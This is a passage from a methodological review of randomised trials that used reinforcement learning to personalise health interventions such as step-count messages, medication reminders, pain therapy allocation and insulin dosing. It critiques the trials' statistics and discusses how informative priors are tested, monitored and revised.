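Lee and colleagues describe inconsistently how often the algorithm explored. They define ε as the probability of choosing one of the 12 actions at random and set it to 0.7 or 0.8, but they also write that a lower ε means more exploration. By their definition, participants would have received the recommended action only 27% to 36% of the time. If ε is instead the probability of following the recommendation, they would have received it 73% to 82% of the time. The results make the second reading more plausible. If the algorithm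 had used its model for at most 30% of its choices, its first-month lead of 218 steps over the random arm would imply that always following the model added more than 700 steps a day over random messages. That is hard to believe, because random messages themselves added only about 78 steps.

### What PEARL found

The team analysed 7,711 of the 13,463 participants. Of the others, 1,522 withdrew, 1,511 had too few days of step data, and the rest did not meet the conditions for analysis. The analysis included 59% of the learning arm (1,993 of 3,403) and 59% of the fixed arm (2,003 of 3,419), but only 55% of the control arm (1,813 of 3,304). Selective dropout is therefore a smaller concern when comparing the learning and fixed arms than when comparing either with the control arm.

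All four groups walked more after joining. The control group went from 5,660 steps a day before the trial to 6,050 in the first month, a larger change than any difference between the arms. The table shows how much more one arm gained than another, in steps per day. The second month was the primary endpoint.

| Comparison | What differs between the arms | Month 1 | Month 2 | Adjusted *p*-value, month 2 |
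|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random against control | Getting messages at all | +78 | +63 | 0.60 |
| Fixed against random | Expert rules instead of chance | −20 | +12 | 0.88 |
| Learning against random | Learned choice instead of chance | +218 | +147 | 0.19 |
| Learning against fixed | Learned choice instead of expert rules | +238 | +135 | 0.20 |
| Learning against control | Messages and learned choice together | +296 | +210 | 0.01, unadjusted |

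In the first month, the learning arm did better than every other arm, with *p*-values of 0.005 or less against the random and fixed arms. In the second month, it clearly outperformed only the control arm. The abstract presents that result among the prespecified primary analyses, but the methods section lists only the first four comparisons in the table. The team registered the trial retrospectively.

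The second-month difference between the learning and fixed arms has a standard error of 81.5 steps, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −25 to +295, so the data are compatible with no advantage or with one as large as in the first month. It is also unclear whether the advantage faded. In a model of daily steps, the learning arm's lead over the control arm changed by −0.6 steps a day, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.2. Lee and colleagues suggest that the algorithm needs a reward that accounts for lasting engagement, because it was designed to increase steps only in the next 24 hours.

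The analysis may also have been less precise than the data allowed. The published standard deviations reproduce the standard errors almost exactly (82.6 versus 82.8 for the comparison of learning with random) if a participant's baseline and later step counts are treated as coming from two different people. One person's step counts in different months are usually correlated, and accounting for this would reduce the standard errors. With a correlation of 0.5, they would fall to about 60, and the learning arm's second-month lead over both the random and the fixed arm would be statistically significant even after correction for multiple tests. However, the published standard errors could also be too small, because standard methods assume that participants are independent, whereas the algorithm pooled data and so made each person's messages depend on other people's results.

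### Why the expert rules did no better than chance

The fixed and random arms differed by 20 steps in the first month and 12 in the second, with a standard error of about 80 in both months. The results are therefore consistent with the expert rules raising or lowering step counts by up to about 150, but they are not evidence that the rules helped.

One possible reason is that the rules had little effect on the mix of messages. Someone who gave every theme the same score got the same mix as the random arm, and small differences between scores shifted it only slightly. Lee and colleagues instead emphasise that barriers change from day to day, for example between work and home, while the survey recorded them once.

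The belief behind the rules, that people need messages about their weakest area, may also have been wrong. On average, participants gave ability one of the highest scores, so the rules treated it as a small barrier and sent fewer messages about it. The learning algorithm instead sent 10% more ability messages than the random arm. Participants also liked these messages best, rating 90% of them favourably. The fixed arm sent many physical opportunity messages, which got the lowest share of favourable ratings, 79%. Participants' comments suggest that these messages often relied on surroundings that people did not have, such as pavements or stairs. A rule that sends them mainly to people who report few opportunities to be active could easily choose the wrong recipients.

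The result is evidence against using this particular set of rules as a fixed constraint. The learning arm also relied on expert knowledge. Experts wrote or approved every message, defined the themes, chose the delivery times and required one message a day, so the algorithm could not learn that some people do better with none. It had the survey answers too, though baseline step patterns, weight and age influenced its model more. The trial did not test the survey's barrier rules as a prior distribution. Such a prior might have made the early messages worse, but pooled data from more than 3,000 people could probably have corrected it.

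### Smaller trials of chosen messages

The REINFORCE trial tested daily text messages encouraging people with type 2 diabetes to take their tablets. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which randomised 60 patients at a Boston hospital. For six months, 29 patients received messages chosen by a contextual bandit, and 31 received only an introduction and occasional technical reminders. Electronic pill bottles recorded when patients took their medication, and the bandit's reward was the share of the day's doses taken.

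The researchers used clinical prior knowledge to design the messages. They chose five features that could vary between messages, including positive or negative framing, a report of how many days the patient had taken their tablets that week, and a mention of loved ones. They wrote 128 messages covering 47 combinations of these features. The algorithm chose a combination, and the system then picked a matching message at random.

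Average adherence was 74.3% with messages and 67.7% without. This gap of 6.6 percentage points has a standard error of about 7.8, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for differences between the groups at the start doubled the gap to 13.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The team had expected a standard deviation of 12.5 points between patients but found about 30.

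Even if the full 13.6-point difference is real, the trial cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of receiving a daily message. Lauffenburger and colleagues deliberately left out a group with generic messages, partly to measure the largest effect the programme could have, and they recommend that a later trial include one.

DIAMANTE did include a group with randomly chosen messages. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which recruited 195 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression from public clinics in San Francisco and online, and analysed 168 of them over 24 weeks. One group received only a weekly question about mood. Two others also received daily feedback on their steps and daily motivational messages, chosen at random for one group and by Thompson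 sampling for the other. The motivational messages again followed COM-B. The algorithm began without earlier data and chose each person's first message at random, so its only clinical prior was the set of messages and categories.

Daily steps rose over the 24 weeks by about 606 in the learning group, 59 in the random group and 136 in the control group. The learning group's faster rise was highly significant, but that group started lower, averaging 2,277 steps on the first day against 3,471 in the random group and 3,701 in the control group. In the team's model, which smooths these figures, the three groups averaged about 3,803, 3,757 and 3,616 steps on the last day. The learning group therefore ended only 46 steps a day ahead of the random group, and much of its gain may be a return to normal after an unusually low start.

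The statistical model also allowed people to have different averages but not different trends. When trends vary between people, such a model overstates the certainty of the difference between groups. The team planned for 276 participants but recruited fewer because of the pandemic.

The learning group also received more messages. The random group got no motivational message on 24% of days, because "no message" was one of the random options. The algorithm chose that option on only 9% of days. The random group got no feedback message on 20% of days, compared with 6% in the learning group. Any true benefit could therefore come from better messages or from more of them. PEARL avoids this problem because all three of its message arms got exactly one message a day.

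A larger trial by some of the same researchers found no overall benefit from using a learning algorithm to choose messages. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (2025), by Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, describes StayWell, a 60-day programme of text messages based on psychotherapy. The team analysed 1,121 adults, who received messages chosen by an algorithm, messages chosen at random, or only a daily question about their mood. Depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24% across the whole trial, with no significant difference between the groups. The team excluded 97 people because a coding error had stopped the algorithm from choosing their messages as intended, which weakens the balance created by randomisation. In an exploratory analysis, people with minimal or mild depression seemed to benefit from the algorithm.

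StayWell's algorithm probably had too little data to learn from. It fitted a separate regression for each person and chose among 21 combinations of message category (seven, including "no message") and time of day (three), so it could try each combination only about three times in 60 days. It seems to have hardly personalised the content. The average participant got about eight messages from each category in both the learning and the random group, and no one in either group got more than 18 from any category. If the algorithm had chosen one category half the time for someone, that person would have received about 30 messages from it. StayWell therefore provides little evidence about whether well-personalised messages help, but it illustrates what can happen when an algorithm learns separately for each person without an informative prior.

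### Therapists' time in chronic pain

In the trials above, the algorithm chose among messages that cost almost nothing to send. For chronic pain, an algorithm can also decide how much of a therapist's time each patient gets. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change thoughts and habits that make pain more disabling, usually takes ten weekly sessions. Therapists are scarce, and *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (Psychiatric News, 2022) reports that many patients get less of this therapy than intended.

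*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes a planned trial with patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One group would get ten full telephone sessions. For the other, an algorithm would choose each week between a full session, a 15-minute call with a therapist and an automated call. In daily automated calls, patients would report their steps and how they were coping, and the algorithm would learn from these reports and from similar patients.

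Experts adapted the content of each kind of session to its length. Under the plan, every patient would start with a full session in the first week, whatever the algorithm predicted. This rule protected patients from starting with an untested automated programme, but it meant that the trial could not show whether some of them needed no full session.

The team simulated the trial in advance and published the prediction that patients in the algorithm group would improve their physical activity 93% as much as those in standard therapy, with 44% of the therapist time. The simulations assumed that anyone who responded to an automated call would also respond to a longer call with a therapist.

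The completed trial randomised 278 patients. *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, 2023) reports that the algorithm used less than half the therapist time, as predicted. Healio (2022) reports that, on a questionnaire about disability from back pain, the algorithm's group scored 0.72 points better at three months (interval from 2.06 points better to 0.62 points worse) and 1.24 points better at six months (interval from 2.48 points better to no difference). Both results met the trial's criterion for showing that the new approach was not meaningfully worse. At six months, significantly more patients in the algorithm's group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability and pain intensity.

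The trial supports replacing ten full sessions with this adaptive programme, which is a useful result for a health service short of therapists. But because it compared two complete ways of delivering therapy, it cannot show that the algorithm's choices mattered. Shorter sessions might have worked equally well for everyone, in which case a fixed schedule using the same amount of therapist time would have been as effective. Daily reporting may also have helped patients in the algorithm's group to notice and manage their pain. To isolate the effect of the learning, a trial would need a third group that received the same daily calls and the same mix of sessions, with the sessions assigned by chance or by a therapist's judgement.

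Piette's later programme, PowerED, is for people who leave an emergency department with pain and report misusing opioid painkillers. Each week the algorithm chose among a brief automated call, a longer automated call and a 20-minute call with a counsellor. It started with equal probabilities for the three options, so it had no informative prior about which worked best. It chose the counsellor call 33.5% of the time in the first five weeks and 16.4% of the time after 125 weeks.

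Over the same period, patients' self-reported risky opioid use improved faster. This analysis covers only the 228 patients who received the programme, not the randomised control group, so changes in who enrolled could explain part of the improvement. The designers also programmed the system to choose an automated call when it predicted equal benefit, so the fall in counsellor calls is partly due to that rule.

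### Smokers' beliefs as well as experts'

Experts and patients may disagree about what helps. Physical activity can make it easier to stop smoking, for example, but smokers don't necessarily think so. A programme that offers only what experts recommend may fail because people do the activities half-heartedly. If it offers only what smokers find useful, they may never build some of the skills they need.

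Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, tried to use the views of both health experts and smokers. With health experts, they assembled 44 activities that prepare people to stop smoking, such as thinking of past successes. They then established which competencies, such as motivation or practical knowledge, each activity builds according to experts and according to smokers. The reward in their model is based on building the competencies that experts consider important. The state includes which competencies the smoker finds useful, because in the model these beliefs affect how much effort the person puts into an activity.

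To train the model, the team ran a micro-randomised trial with 542 smokers. Each smoker had up to five sessions with a virtual coach over at least nine days, and in each session the coach proposed a randomly chosen activity. Randomisation keeps the data free of the confounding that affects hospital records.

The team then compared policies in simulations based on these data. Taking a person's current competencies into account improved competency building by up to 22%, and considering which competencies the person found useful added a further 13%. The coach's short persuasive activities could change smokers' beliefs, but the effects may have been too small for an optimal policy to use.

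These percentages are much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison of policies. No participant received activities chosen by the learned policy, and the simulated smokers respond according to the model the team fitted. The study also measured preparation for quitting, so it cannot show whether more people would stop smoking. A trial could test the 13% directly by randomising smokers to a policy that uses their own beliefs or to the same policy without them. This would cleanly test one piece of prior knowledge, the assumption that perceived usefulness determines effort.

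### Insulin doses

Drug doses chosen by reinforcement learning have reached patients only under close supervision. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a dosing system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. One part predicts how a patient's blood glucose will respond, and another learns doses by trial and error on those predictions. The second part also learns to imitate the doses clinicians gave, which keeps its recommendations within their usual range. The clinical prior is therefore past practice, as in most offline methods.

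The team tested the system on 16 patients. Their average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), with no episodes of severe low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, and hospital patients whose insulin is adjusted daily would be expected to improve anyway. The trial shows that the system could run on a ward without obvious harm, but not that its doses were better than a doctor's.

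Several of the same researchers later ran a related randomised trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). For five days, 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals received insulin doses either recommended by an algorithm or set by senior specialists. Glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 76.4% of the time in the algorithm group and 73.6% in the specialist group, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (interval −2.7 to 8.0). This met the criterion the team had set in advance, that the algorithm be no more than 6 points worse. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

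Ying and colleagues describe a machine-learning system trained on health records but do not call it reinforcement learning, so the trial may not test a learned policy in the sense used here. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, includes this trial and warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different methods. Results from one system are therefore poor evidence about another.

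The comparison also does not show what produced the good result. Endocrinologists chose the type of insulin regimen for each patient, and the algorithm adjusted only the doses. A doctor reviewed every recommendation and accepted 752 of 760, so human correction can have had little direct effect. But an algorithm that has learned from records of good care could match specialists by imitating them. To show that reinforcement learning adds something, a trial would have to compare it with a system that only imitates clinicians, or with an ordinary dosing formula. Five days is also too short to observe the diabetes complications that better control should prevent.

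### Informative against vague priors

None of these trials randomised people to an informative or a vague prior in an otherwise identical algorithm, though another, smaller trial may have done so. Oralytics and HeartSteps V2 started with informative priors, while DIAMANTE and PowerED started with little or no information about which option worked best. Comparing their results would not be a reliable way to judge the priors, because the trials differ in almost everything else.

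Two newer trials will add comparisons, but neither will test the effect of clinical priors. In LowSalt4Life 2, the salt-reduction trial that Gonzalez and colleagues describe, the second randomisation compares the learning algorithm with a fixed 80% chance of a notification. This tests the value of learned timing, although the algorithm may also change how many notifications people get. It does not test the priors, because everyone who switches to the algorithm starts with the same ones.

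*Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior* (Caro, 2025) describes a trial of exercise plans with 500 university students, scheduled for early 2026. One group chooses its own workouts, another chooses with recommendations from a contextual bandit, and a third gets an automated plan without choice. Exercise professionals checked the workouts, and a pilot study supplied data to calibrate the algorithm. The trial can show whether students do better when they can overrule a recommendation. It can't show whether the pilot data helped, because that would require withholding the data from the algorithm for some students.

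A direct test of a prior would need many participants, because the difference is probably small and mostly temporary. Suppose an informative prior added about 73 steps a day, a third of what learning gained over random messages in PEARL's first month. At the precision PEARL reported, a trial would need roughly 18,000 analysed participants per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. About 6,000 per arm would be enough if each person's baseline steps correlated at 0.7 with their later steps and the analysis used that correlation. A trial that measured only the first two weeks might find a larger difference, because an algorithm depends most on its prior then.

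Pooling also makes the effect of a prior harder to measure. If everyone in an arm shares one algorithm, a two-arm trial compares a single run with an informative prior to a single run with a vague one. The same algorithm can learn different policies in different runs, so even a trial with thousands of participants would not show whether a difference between the arms came from the prior or from chance.

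A better design would divide people into many small groups and randomise the groups, with a separate algorithm learning from each group's pooled data. With 2,000 participants in 40 groups of 50, for example, 20 groups could start with the informative prior and 20 with a vague one. The variation between groups with the same prior would show how much results differ by chance. Small groups would also keep the prior influential for longer. In a drug-dosing trial, the vague prior would have to stay within limits that clinicians consider safe, so the trial could test the starting beliefs inside those limits but not the limits themselves.

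## Inspections of algorithms that ran in trials

Researchers can learn something about a prior without randomising participants to different priors. The trial software saves each state, probability, action and reward, along with the algorithm's estimates after every update. Researchers can use these records to check whether data moved the estimates away from the prior, and whether that change reflects participants' responses or only chance.

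### The resampling test

Chance alone can produce a convincing trend. If a prompt has no effect in some state, but the algorithm happens to send several prompts just before good brushing sessions in the first weeks, its estimate of the prompt's effect in that state rises. Each later update reuses all the earlier data, so the estimate can stay high for weeks and look like steady learning on a plot.

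Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for such false trends. It has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of what the algorithm currently estimates. The usual one is the standardised advantage, which is the posterior mean of the advantage in a state divided by its posterior standard deviation. At 0 the algorithm is undecided, and at 2 it gives a 98% probability that the action helps.
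2. Fit a model of each participant to the trial's data, then change the model so that the action has no effect in the state of interest.
3. Run the whole algorithm on these altered participants several hundred times, with the same prior and the same update schedule as in the trial.
4. Compare the real estimates with those from the reruns. If hardly any rerun drifts as far as the real trial did, chance is an unlikely explanation.

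The reruns start from the trial's own prior so that researchers do not mistake the prior's effect for learning. In Oralytics, the standardised advantage of prompting people who had opened the app was about 0.9 before anyone had joined. If it had stayed there, a plot would have shown a consistent preference for prompting that came entirely from the prior.

### What the Oralytics algorithm learned

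Trella and colleagues applied the test to 16 states, rerunning the trial 500 times for each. Each state combined the time of day (morning or evening), recent brushing (good or poor, about 100 or 28 seconds), recent prompts (many or few, 45% or 20% of decision times), and whether the person had opened the app the day before. They concluded that the algorithm had really learned that prompts help in some states and not in others. The table shows the three states they highlighted. Its second column follows from the published prior.

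| State | Probability under the prior that a prompt helps | Apparent lesson from the trial | Verdict from the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing, few prompts, app not opened | 50% | Prompts help | Real |
| Morning, good brushing, many prompts, app opened | 82% | Prompts do not help | Real |
| Morning, poor brushing, many prompts, app not opened | 50% | Prompts help | Chance |

The result for people who had opened the app is the most relevant to the prior. The designers had started from a gain of 53 seconds for these people, but the trial's data reversed it in at least this state. The prior's standard deviation was wide enough to allow the reversal.

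The evidence is weaker for this state than for the evening one. In the simulator, a prompt never shortens the next brushing session, so prompts in the reruns either help or have no effect in every other state. The algorithm uses one linear model for all states, so some of that benefit probably leaks into its estimate for the state under test. The adjustment that removes the effect in that state also works only on average over the days of the trial, before the simulator replaces negative effects with zero, so a small benefit remains on some days. The estimated effects in the reruns are therefore probably too high, which makes the test stricter for a finding that prompts help and more lenient for a finding that they do not.

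Trella and colleagues judged the results from plots, without a numerical cut-off. With 16 independent tests and a 5% false alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 56%. The results for the 16 states are not independent, however, because the algorithm calculates them all from the same five coefficients, so they are not 16 separate findings either.

### The HeartSteps check

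Ghosh and colleagues first used the test on a HeartSteps trial with 91 participants. Because the algorithm learned separately for each person, they could examine individuals. They measured the share of days on which the estimated advantage of a walking suggestion, minus the algorithm's estimate of future harm, was above zero. If that share was at least 90% or at most 10%, the algorithm seemed to have a consistent estimate of whether suggestions benefited that person.

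The team also examined three features that the designers expected to change the effect of a suggestion. Variation is whether the person's steps at that time of day had recently varied more than usual, location is whether the person was at home or work rather than somewhere else, and engagement is whether they had used the app more than usual the day before. For each feature, the team counted the people for whom the algorithm nearly always estimated a larger benefit at one value than at the other, and compared that count with the counts from 500 reruns in which the feature made no difference.

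| Pattern in the estimates | Participants with enough data | Participants with the pattern | Count in the no-effect reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions nearly always help, or nearly always don't | 63 | 18 | At least as high in about 20% of reruns |
| Suggestions nearly always help | 63 | 17 | Lower in every rerun |
| Suggestions nearly always don't help | 63 | 1 | Higher in every rerun |
| Benefit depends on variation | 60 | 39 | Lower in every rerun |
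| Benefit depends on location | 12 | 7 | Lower in every rerun |
| Benefit depends on engagement | 43 | 4 | Generally higher |

The total of 18 could easily be due to chance, but the 17 positive cases could not. In reruns where suggestions had no effect, most of the cases were people for whom the algorithm advised against sending suggestions. This is probably because HeartSteps subtracts an estimate of future harm, so a suggestion with no effect looks worse than sending none. When the team compared each of the 18 people with their own reruns, the pattern held for 13 and could be due to chance for the other five.

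The scientists included engagement in the model on their own judgement, with a prior mean of zero. Contrary to the designers' expectations, there was no sign in the data that it mattered, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the designers reconsider how they define it. The prior did not favour an effect in either direction, so being wrong about engagement probably did participants little harm.

The test assumes that the algorithm's reward model is correct and that people respond in the same way throughout the trial. It reuses each person's actual unexplained variation, so the reruns differ only in which suggestions the algorithm happened to send, and the results may not apply to new participants. The rule that converts estimates into probabilities changed for a few people during the trial, but the reruns used the intended rule throughout. Passing the test shows that the algorithm responded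 to real differences in reward, but not that participants walked more than they would have under the prior alone.

The first rows of the table leave out 28 of the 91 participants, because the system could rarely consider a suggestion for them and their estimates were unreliable. The algorithm had the least data on these people, so the prior determined more of their treatment than anyone else's, and the check cannot show whether the prior suited them.

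Researchers could also recalculate the final estimates from the saved data under a much wider prior, which would take little work and would not require a simulator. If the conclusions for a person changed, that person's treatment still depended on the prior at the end of the trial. The recalculation could not show which suggestions the algorithm would have sent under the wider prior.

### Monitoring and fallbacks

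During a trial, the team also needs to know whether the software is working as designed. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sorts problems into three levels. Red problems, such as sending someone an unreasonable number of prompts, harm participants' experience or ruin the data and need an immediate fix. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing as intended. Green problems need only careful documentation, so that analysts can allow for them later.

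A fallback is a procedure, agreed before the trial, that replaces a step of the algorithm when that step fails. Oralytics had three fallbacks and used all of them.

| Failure | Dates | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's software went down | 16–17 November 2023 | 23 each day | Phone used its last stored schedule |
| Algorithm's software went down | 24–25 January 2024 | 24 each day | Phone used its last stored schedule |
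| Algorithm could not read its own database | 30 October, 17 November, 21 February | 1, 1 and 5 | Prompts sent with probability 0.5 |
| Data on app use did not arrive | 25–30 November, 15–16 December | 1 each day | Record saved but left out of the update |

Together, these failures affected about 109 (2%) of the 5,530 days that participants spent in the trial. Stored schedules limited the damage, because every morning the system drew up a schedule for all the days each person had left. The first two weeks of each schedule were based on the person's latest known brushing, and after that prompts were sent with probability 0.5. During a two-day outage, people's prompts therefore followed a slightly outdated schedule.

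The choice of fallback also reflects clinical judgement. A coin toss can reasonably replace the algorithm's decision about a tooth-brushing prompt because a badly timed prompt does little harm. In an insulin trial, the fallback would have to be a dose that a clinician had already approved.

Both automated checks and staff caught faults. In one case, an automatic email alerted the team to missing data on app use, and they found that the growing number of participants had pushed the system over its limit on requests per minute. In another, staff looking at the trial's dashboard noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had not waited long enough for its response and had sent blank schedules to some phones. The engineers fixed this the next business day.

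Trella and colleagues' 2026 paper on monitoring compares Oralytics with MiWaves, a cannabis trial with 122 participants. The Oralytics team had little time before the trial and wrote broad checks, so they spent more time afterwards finding the cause of each alarm. The MiWaves team wrote more specific checks and solved problems faster. They also added a new check after the server twice ran short of memory and the algorithm crashed. Both teams checked for unreasonable numbers of prompts and for probabilities outside the permitted limits, and found neither.

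### Errors that monitoring misses

These checks detect broken software but not mistaken assumptions. Trella and colleagues count only technical faults, such as malformed data, as failures of learning, and exclude "bad initialization, distribution shifts, statistical efficiency". Their definition therefore leaves out a poor prior, which is a bad initialisation, and a prior from the wrong population, which involves a distribution shift.

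Suppose that prompts add 5 seconds of brushing for 61 of 72 participants and subtract 10 seconds for the other 11, and that the prior favours prompting everyone. The average effect is a gain of 2.7 seconds, so an algorithm that pools everyone's data will correctly learn that prompts help on average and will keep prompting the 11. Their data arrive on time, their prompt probabilities stay between 0.2 and 0.8, and they get a normal number of prompts, so no alarm goes off. The resampling test would not reveal the problem either, because the algorithm's estimate of the average effect is right.

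An analyst could find the harm after the trial. If prompts were sent with even odds, the complete records of 11 people give their average effect with a standard error of about 3.2 seconds, so a loss of 10 seconds would be detectable. But the analyst would have to know which 11 people to group together. A planned comparison may find the harm if it varies with something the trial recorded, such as age or the number of teeth, but will probably miss it if it varies with something unrecorded, such as shift work.

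A team could do part of this analysis during the trial by naming groups in advance and comparing the algorithm's predictions with each group's actual brushing every week. Because the team cannot redesign the algorithm midway, it would also have to decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, for example by lowering the limit on prompts for that group. These checks would be slow to detect problems in small groups, and with many groups they would raise false alarms. They would supplement a full evaluation, which Trella and colleagues say is possible for an online algorithm only after the trial ends.

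### Setting the next prior

Gazi and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in practice as a cycle in which a team runs an algorithm, analyses the data and runs a revised version. When the weekly updates in a trial correct a prior, later participants in that trial benefit. Participants in future trials also benefit if the team carries the correction into the next design.

The Oralytics team planned a second phase for spring 2025, and Trella and colleagues intended to use the resampling results to guide the redesign. Zhang and colleagues describe this phase as a two-arm trial that compares standard dental care with the same care plus Oralytics, using a revised algorithm. The assumed gain of 53 seconds for people who have opened the app is an obvious candidate for revision. The resampling results mostly supported keeping the algorithm's features, since some of them helped it distinguish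 states where prompts work from states where they do not.

The simplest way to revise the prior would be to use the first trial's posterior distribution, but this could make the algorithm overconfident. The pooled records of 72 people give the average effect of a prompt with a standard error of about 1.2 seconds. If that became the prior's standard deviation, a second trial of the same size would get only half the weight in the final estimate. If the true average effect among its participants differed by 5 seconds, the final estimate would still be off by 2.5 seconds. If the designers instead allow for a typical shift of 5 seconds between trials, the standard deviation becomes √(1.2² + 5²), or about 5.1 seconds, and the new data get 95% of the weight. The designers have to judge how large this allowance should be, because they cannot estimate the variation between trials from one trial.

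A prior built from an earlier trial also depends on how that trial collected its data. Zhang and colleagues showed that the estimated treatment effect can change sign when researchers repeat the same trial. A team that turned such an estimate into a prior would carry a chance result from one trial into the next. Oralytics uses a smoothing function partly to guard against this.

ADAPT avoids the problem because its prior comes from a trial that randomised every activity suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.5. The new trial was due to start in autumn 2026. Its participants also get suggestions at random for at least the first week, so the prior affects their treatment only after that. The team plans to check its models again after the trial.

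### Whose data made the prior

A prior reflects the people whose data were used to build it. Of the 43 people who completed the earlier ADAPT trial, the team excluded 15 before building its simulator. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* says that the prior for the new trial will come from all "eligible" participants of the earlier one. If the same rules define eligibility, the prior will be based on 28 people and will leave out more than a third of those who completed the trial.

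Seven of the 15 already felt very positive about physical activity, scoring at least 6 out of 7 every week or 7 in the first week. The team excluded them because the algorithm is meant for people with room to improve. That is reasonable if the new trial has few people like them. If it has many, the prior will probably overstate how much suggestions can help them, since their scores can hardly rise, and frequent suggestions will still burden them. The seven supplied usable data, so the team could test the prior on their records before relying on it for similar people.

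The other eight had too little data. Three lacked only wristband data, four lacked only weekly or daily surveys, and one lacked both. The weekly survey measures the reward directly, so the team could hardly have estimated the reward from people who never completed one. Those people's other records could still have helped estimate other parts of the model, such as how suggestions affect steps or app use.

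The exclusions matter more because the ADAPT algorithm learns separately for each person. Participants who rarely fill in surveys give it little data to correct the prior, so the prior will guide their treatment for longest, even though it represents them least. If the new trial attracts the same mix of people as the earlier one, about 26 of the 75 who get personalised suggestions will resemble someone the team left out.

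Recruitment rules can have the same effect before a trial begins. Oralytics is meant to support marginalised people at risk of dental disease, but its trial required fluent English, a smartphone with a data plan and Wi-Fi at home, and excluded people whose living situation was too unstable for consistent data collection. Most of these conditions follow from the use of a toothbrush and an app. But a prior built from this trial would be a weak guide for patients who share a phone or move often, and the designers would need to widen it before using it for those patients.

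### Who revises it

In the trials described here, the people who design the algorithm also revise its prior. The boards that oversee a trial have narrower duties. An ethics board approves the study protocol, and a data and safety monitoring board, if the trial has one, monitors participants' safety and data quality. Gazi and colleagues stress that people must oversee the analyses between deployments and the revisions that follow, but this leaves open who should do so.

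Trella and colleagues recommend that the teams responsible for the algorithm, the app and the central software agree before a trial who will document which incidents. A similar agreement for the prior could name who will re-examine each value, what data they will use, which groups they will check separately and when they will report. At least one reviewer should be someone who did not choose the original values, because designers may be slow to look for faults in their own judgement.

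Responsibility becomes less clear when an algorithm leaves research. Zhang and colleagues point out that a health service that adopts a successful digital programme would also adopt its learning algorithm. The service would be using a prior it did not set, possibly after the original team had moved on. If it bought the algorithm from a commercial supplier, it would need every value in the prior and its origin, as the Oralytics team published. It would also need a contract that specifies who must act if the values turn out to be wrong.
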